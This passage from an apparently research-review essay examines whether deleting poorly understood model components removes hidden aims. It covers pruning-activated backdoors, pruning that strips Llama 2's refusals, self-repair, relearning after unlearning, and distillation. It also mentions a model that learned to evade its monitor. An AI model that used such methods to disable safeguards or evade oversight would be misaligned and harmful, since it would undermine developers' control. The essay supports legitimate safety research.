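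An attacker can use pruning to switch a backdoor on. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) demonstrates this with a small classifier of handwritten digits that responds to the trigger only after somebody prunes it in a particular pattern. The attacker has to know roughly how the defender will prune, so a developer who prunes its own model is at less risk from this attack.

These networks are much simpler than current language models, so the success rates may not carry over. A backdoor like Kumar's responds to the meaning of a line in the prompt. To recognise the year and write code, the model presumably uses neurons that it also uses for ordinary tasks, so idle neurons are an even less promising place to look.

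### Deleting safeguards by accident

Pruning can make a model more dangerous by removing its ability to refuse. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights responsible for refusals in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight mattered with a formula:

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss|

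The product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The team calculated this once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary tasks. They then removed the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary tasks.

After less than 3 percent of its weights were removed, the 7-billion-weight model refused almost no harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. Three of the tests offer two answers per question and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.38. A fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would therefore remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

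A second method, which did less damage, removed a few directions from each weight matrix while sparing those most important for ordinary tasks. The model then failed to refuse 71 percent of harmful requests under normal conditions, but its accuracy was still 0.58. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so some of these answers may have been useless to a criminal. Even so, a developer who checked only the accuracy scores would have missed the problem.

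The team removed these weights on purpose, whereas someone following the deletion rule would try to keep the safeguards. But removing 10 percent of the weights at random also did harm, pushing accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakening the model's refusals. When the team instead removed the weights that mattered least for refusals, accuracy stayed much higher and the model became slightly more resistant to one kind of attack. The outcome depends on which weights are removed, and the deletion rule chooses them by whether people understand them, not by whether they matter for safety.

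Researchers understand some of the mechanisms behind refusals, so the rule would probably keep part of them. But as the scrambled malware request suggested, a pruned model might refuse plain requests and miss disguised ones. A standard list of harmful requests would not reveal this, so developers would also need to test the model with jailbreaks that were in neither its training data nor its SAE's.

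## Whether deleted behaviour stays deleted

Even if every test shows that a deletion has removed some bad behaviour, the behaviour may come back. The remaining components can immediately take over the function of the deleted ones, or the further training that a heavily pruned model usually needs can restore the behaviour.

### Components that take over at once

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model with 7 billion weights completes facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer at a time and measured the drop in the model's raw score, or logit, for its preferred next word. The drop was often much smaller than the layer's contribution to that score, because a later attention layer contributed more and some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was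 in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

Researchers call this self-repair. It occurred even though this model was trained without dropout, which had been one early explanation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to develop backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect for single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from word to word that it sometimes more than made up for the loss. Some of it required no backup component, because the rescaling step that affected Drori's pruned circuits enlarges the remaining contributions whenever one is removed. This rescaling made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing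 and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

They traced another part of the repair to neurons that partly cancel what earlier components do. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. No component has taken on a new function, even though the network appears to have repaired 0.7 of the damage.

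Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then turned those neurons' signal down gradually, through zero and into reverse, and measured the contributions of 81 later components. A backup that switches on when the main component fails would contribute a constant amount and then jump. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead followed a straight line, at least until the signal was fully reversed:

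contribution = a + g × λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. For 52 components, g was negative. If a is 1 and g is −3, for example, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 without the signal. The intact model therefore already has the capacity to compensate for a deletion. The team could partly predict the size of g from the weights alone.

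Larger models may compensate less for deleted parts. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary-and-John task, in six models of one family. They compared the models at the point where removing these heads should have reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12 logits. This is partly because certain other heads in the small model normally suppress the right name by about 1.1 logits, and suppress it less when its score drops. In the large model, such heads suppress it by only 0.2 logits, so reducing that suppression recovers less.

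This result comes from one simple task, and the largest model is small by current standards. If the pattern holds more widely, deletions from large models will be more lasting, but they will also do more damage to useful abilities, which lose the same protection.

Self-repair is probably a bigger problem when removing one known fault than when removing everything unexplained, because removing everything unexplained also deletes any backup that nobody understands. The remaining danger is a backup among the parts that people think they understand. Such backups are easy to mislabel because they may do little while the main component is working, which is why ablating heads one at a time was a poor way to find the backups in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes removing the three main heads first and then ranking the others by how much their contributions grew, which raised the score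 to 0.94. But this method requires researchers to know which main components to remove, and they would not know that for an aim they had not discovered.

The same difficulty affects SAE features. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that researchers can still recover information from a model's activations after ablating the features that represent it.

Whole behaviours can sometimes recover too. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B's answers off topic by altering its activations. In 3.8 percent of trials, the model corrected itself partway through the answer. Setting 26 SAE features associated with self-correction to zero lowered that rate only to 2.8 percent, so most of the ability must have depended on something else. The parallel with deletion is loose, because steering adds a signal instead of removing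 a part.

### Training that rebuilds what was removed

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested what happens when developers prune a model and then retrain it. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked its neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and removed the top half. The model's F1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how many of its answers are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

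The knowledge of place names had been most concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining it was most concentrated two layers earlier. The neurons that came to hold it had often responded to something similar before. One that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" after retraining. A label from before the pruning would no longer describe this neuron properly, and a good new label would be harder to write. Retraining can therefore restore a deleted function while making the rest of the model harder to understand.

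However, the retraining data were full of place names, so the experiment shows that a pruned network can relearn a task. Recovering an ability without relevant training data would be more surprising. Lo and colleagues also removed half the neurons at random from another small model, and it eventually recovered too.

Research on unlearning comes closer to the second possibility. Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, while keeping the rest. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight of these methods and concluded that 16 steps of fine-tuning can easily undo them. In August 2026, the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported that dozens of steps were still consistently enough to undo the best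 methods.

A model that quickly recovers deleted facts could still be learning them again if the fine-tuning data contain them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, controlled for this by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. It reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of that accuracy is luck, but most of the information had evidently remained in the weights.

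Fine-tuning can bring back removed content even when nobody is trying to recover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that this happened after training on harmless data that contained none of the target material, and identifies syntax as a hidden cause. Ideally, a model that had never learned the content would not produce it after the same training. This result is the most relevant of these to a developer who deletes something unknown and then continues ordinary training.

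Newer methods have a mixed record. The method in *BLADE* (2026) made a model forget far more thoroughly than seven alternatives did in one comparison, but the forgetting still weakened after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten text. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the best variant produced a model that stayed close to one that had never learned the removed data, even after retraining on a tenth of that data. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a model that handles images was retrained on a fifth of the removed data, and its accuracy on the removed data rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent. Deeb and Roger caution that a method can look more durable when the model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning than when it learned them in its original training. This matters for misalignment because a hidden aim could have formed at either stage.

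### Deleting again and again

A developer might respond to relearning by deleting again each time something unexplained reappears. But repeated deletion selects for whatever the labelling method marks as understood.

After each deletion, retraining rebuilds some of the lost functions wherever it can. The next deletion removes those that end up in components nobody can label and leaves those in components that people believe they understand. Over many rounds, the model accumulates functions that people believe they understand. The developer wants this for useful functions that people really can read, but a harmful function also survives if it is rebuilt just once in components that people mislabel as harmless.

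Suppose a harmful function comes back after every deletion, each time with a 10 percent chance of landing in a part of the model that inspectors wrongly approve. The chance that it escapes deletion within ten rounds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Within twenty rounds, it is about 88 percent. This can happen even if the model is not scheming and contains nothing that represents the inspectors.

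The evidence for this argument is patchy. Lo and colleagues showed that functions can return in different neurons, but they pruned only once. Ofria's simulated organisms evolved to pass repeated inspections, but they did so by mutation over many generations. The model in Ward and colleagues' banana example also learned to evade its monitor, but that monitor lowered the reward, so every update pushed the model towards whatever the monitor missed. Deletion between rounds of training only removes some of what training happened to produce, without pushing the model towards evasion, so a developer who deletes once or twice applies very little selection. None of these experiments involved repeatedly labelling, pruning and retraining a language model, and the 10 percent in the example is invented.

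Using several labelling methods would help. If two methods each missed the harmful function 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 1 percent of the time, and the risk over ten rounds would fall to about 10 percent. A harmful function that had to pass more tests might also be smaller or clumsier, and so less dangerous. But the methods may miss the same things, so it may be more useful to keep one back for inspecting the final model, as Goodfire suggests for training.

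### Starting again with fresh weights

The most promising way to counter relearning is to discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, on Korean text as well as English. Judging by its behaviour, the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as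 slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar for small models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Developers do not normally have a perfect teacher, so the team repeated the test with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Fresh students again relearned what had been removed far more slowly than their teachers did. However, one unlearning method had worked poorly on the arithmetic teacher, and the removal was also less durable in its student.

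Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights instead of replacing them:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40 percent of its old value and gains a little noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the teacher. A higher α made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80 percent as much compute. The team had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data.

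The method did less well in a more realistic test, which tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from a 2-billion-weight Gemma model. The removal became more durable, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88 percent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, using only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training. For a frontier model, even 60 percent of the original compute would be very expensive. But many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, and they could do the deletion before distilling.

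Writing the understood part out as a new program, as the commenter in the 2020 thread suggested, goes further because it leaves no old weights to recover anything from and involves no imitation of a teacher's outputs. But a removed ability might still return quickly if somebody trained the new system. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, because the speed also depends on how training changes the network.

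### From known content to unknown content

Nearly all this evidence concerns content that the researchers had chosen, such as Korean or a list of dates. A model can behave exactly as if such content were gone while its weights still make the content easy to restore, and the same should be true of an unknown aim. Good test results after a deletion are therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave after its next round of training.

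The benefit of fresh weights may carry over too. A student model learns from its teacher's outputs on the training text. If a hidden aim has no effect on those outputs, the student has nothing to imitate, so distillation might remove the aim even if nobody knows it exists and nothing was deleted beforehand. But an aim that slightly affects many ordinary answers could pass to the student, and Lee and colleagues did not test for that.

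Other parts of the method also depend on knowing the target. The team used samples of Korean to suppress Korean in the teacher, and more samples to check how fast it came back. A developer would have no samples of an unknown aim, and could not filter it out of later training data. However, the fine-tuning attacks in these studies deliberately targeted the removed material, so an unknown aim would probably return more slowly during ordinary training.

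Models also acquire aims differently from languages. A model can't learn Korean without some contact with Korean, but it may develop an unwanted aim because that aim earns reward in training. A student with entirely fresh weights could therefore develop the same aim if developers trained it on the same tasks with the same rewards.

Researchers could measure much of this by extending a test that nobody has yet run. One team would plant an aim in a model, and a second team, not knowing the aim, would delete the parts it did not understand. The first team would check for the aim after the deletion, and again after further ordinary training and in a student model distilled from the edited model.
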